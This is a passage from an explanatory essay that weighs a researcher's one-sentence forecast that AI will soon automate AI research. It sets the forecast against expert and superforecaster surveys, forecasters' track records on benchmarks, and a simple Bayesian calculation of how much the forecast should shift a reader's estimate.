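which leads to about May 2028. At Ba's deadline, coding would be only about 3.3 times as fast as without AI. Kokotajlo also compared real progress with *AI 2027*, the group's earlier scenario of very rapid automation. He thought reality was moving at about 75% of the scenario's pace, which gives mid-2027. Both dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

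If AI automated coding, people would still do other research work. Wiblin points out that coding takes up less of the staff's time as AI takes it over, and that automating messier work could take many years longer.

Some surveys give much later dates because they cover a much harder milestone. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI) before 2100 and, if it came, expected it in 2050. To count as AGI, a system had to outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the tasks of every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. AI could automate AI research long before it met that standard.

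In a pilot survey for METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025), the median expert gave a 20% chance that automated research would make AI progress three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, gave an 8% chance. None of the three readings of Ba's forecast requires a speed-up that large.

Ba set no threshold for his forecast, and vague definitions can leave a forecast unresolved even after the event. A month after OpenAI announced its research intern, FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting company, gave only a 43% chance that it met a milestone requiring the system to be "autonomous". FutureSearch gave about a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report before the end of 2027 that it had crossed its own threshold for automated AI research.

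Forecasters have often underestimated how quickly AI would improve on benchmarks. In 2022, experts expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030 and superforecasters expected it in 2035, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. It happened in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* describes a survey from late 2025 in which the median expert expected the best score on a set of hard programming problems to reach 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached that score shortly after the survey closed.

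Forecasters don't always underestimate AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast for benchmarks related to AI R&D was mostly accurate. Forecasters who underestimate benchmark results also may not be underestimating automation, since the length of the internal tasks that OpenAI's models can do has grown much more slowly than benchmarks implied.

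### How much weight to give Ba's forecast

Ba's technical knowledge is a good reason to take him seriously. Millions of training runs depend on methods he helped invent. As head of research, he would have seen models and training plans months before the public did.

Ba's inside knowledge was limited, though. xAI had reportedly moved most of his work to colleagues by the new year, and it was behind OpenAI and Anthropic in coding agents, which are central to automating research. Ba probably knew less about progress at those companies than their own employees did. Some of those employees expected equally fast change. Transformer reported that many staff at leading companies thought AI would soon automate their jobs, and some considered the end of 2026 plausible. Anthropic had also predicted that AI would be able to do almost all the remote work at a typical company by early 2027. In Redwood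 Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, Greenblatt expected that prediction to fail.

Ba was also writing at a time of excitement about AI agents, when many programmers had recently concluded from Claude Opus 4.5 that agents could finally do substantial work on their own. According to Wiblin, Karpathy called agents "slop" in October 2025 and was comparing them to a powerful alien tool two months later. People at a company trying to catch up with its rivals also have a reason to hope that a new technique will soon change the competition. Ba was leaving, so he had less need to promote xAI, but he probably still owned shares and clearly wanted to part on good terms.

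The most serious weakness of Ba's forecast is its brevity. He wrote one sentence without defining his terms or giving an argument, and he doesn't seem to have a public record of dated forecasts that readers could check. Cotra and Greenblatt defined the events they were forecasting, gave probabilities, explained their reasoning and admitted where earlier forecasts were wrong.

If Ba meant a closed loop, his sentence should change a reader's mind only a little. Suppose the reader starts from Cotra's 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. If someone in Ba's position were twice as likely to write that sentence when a closed loop was coming within a year as when it wasn't, the odds would rise to 2 to 9, or about 18%. To make a closed loop more likely than not, that ratio would have to be more than nine. A single sentence is too weak as evidence for that when so many of his peers were just as excited.

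Ba deserves more credit if he meant a directed loop, though none of these forecasters gave a probability for such a loop. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI R&D in the month Ba posted his forecast and 26% by August, so he was right to expect a large change soon. Without his reasoning, it is hard to tell how much of that was luck rather than insight.
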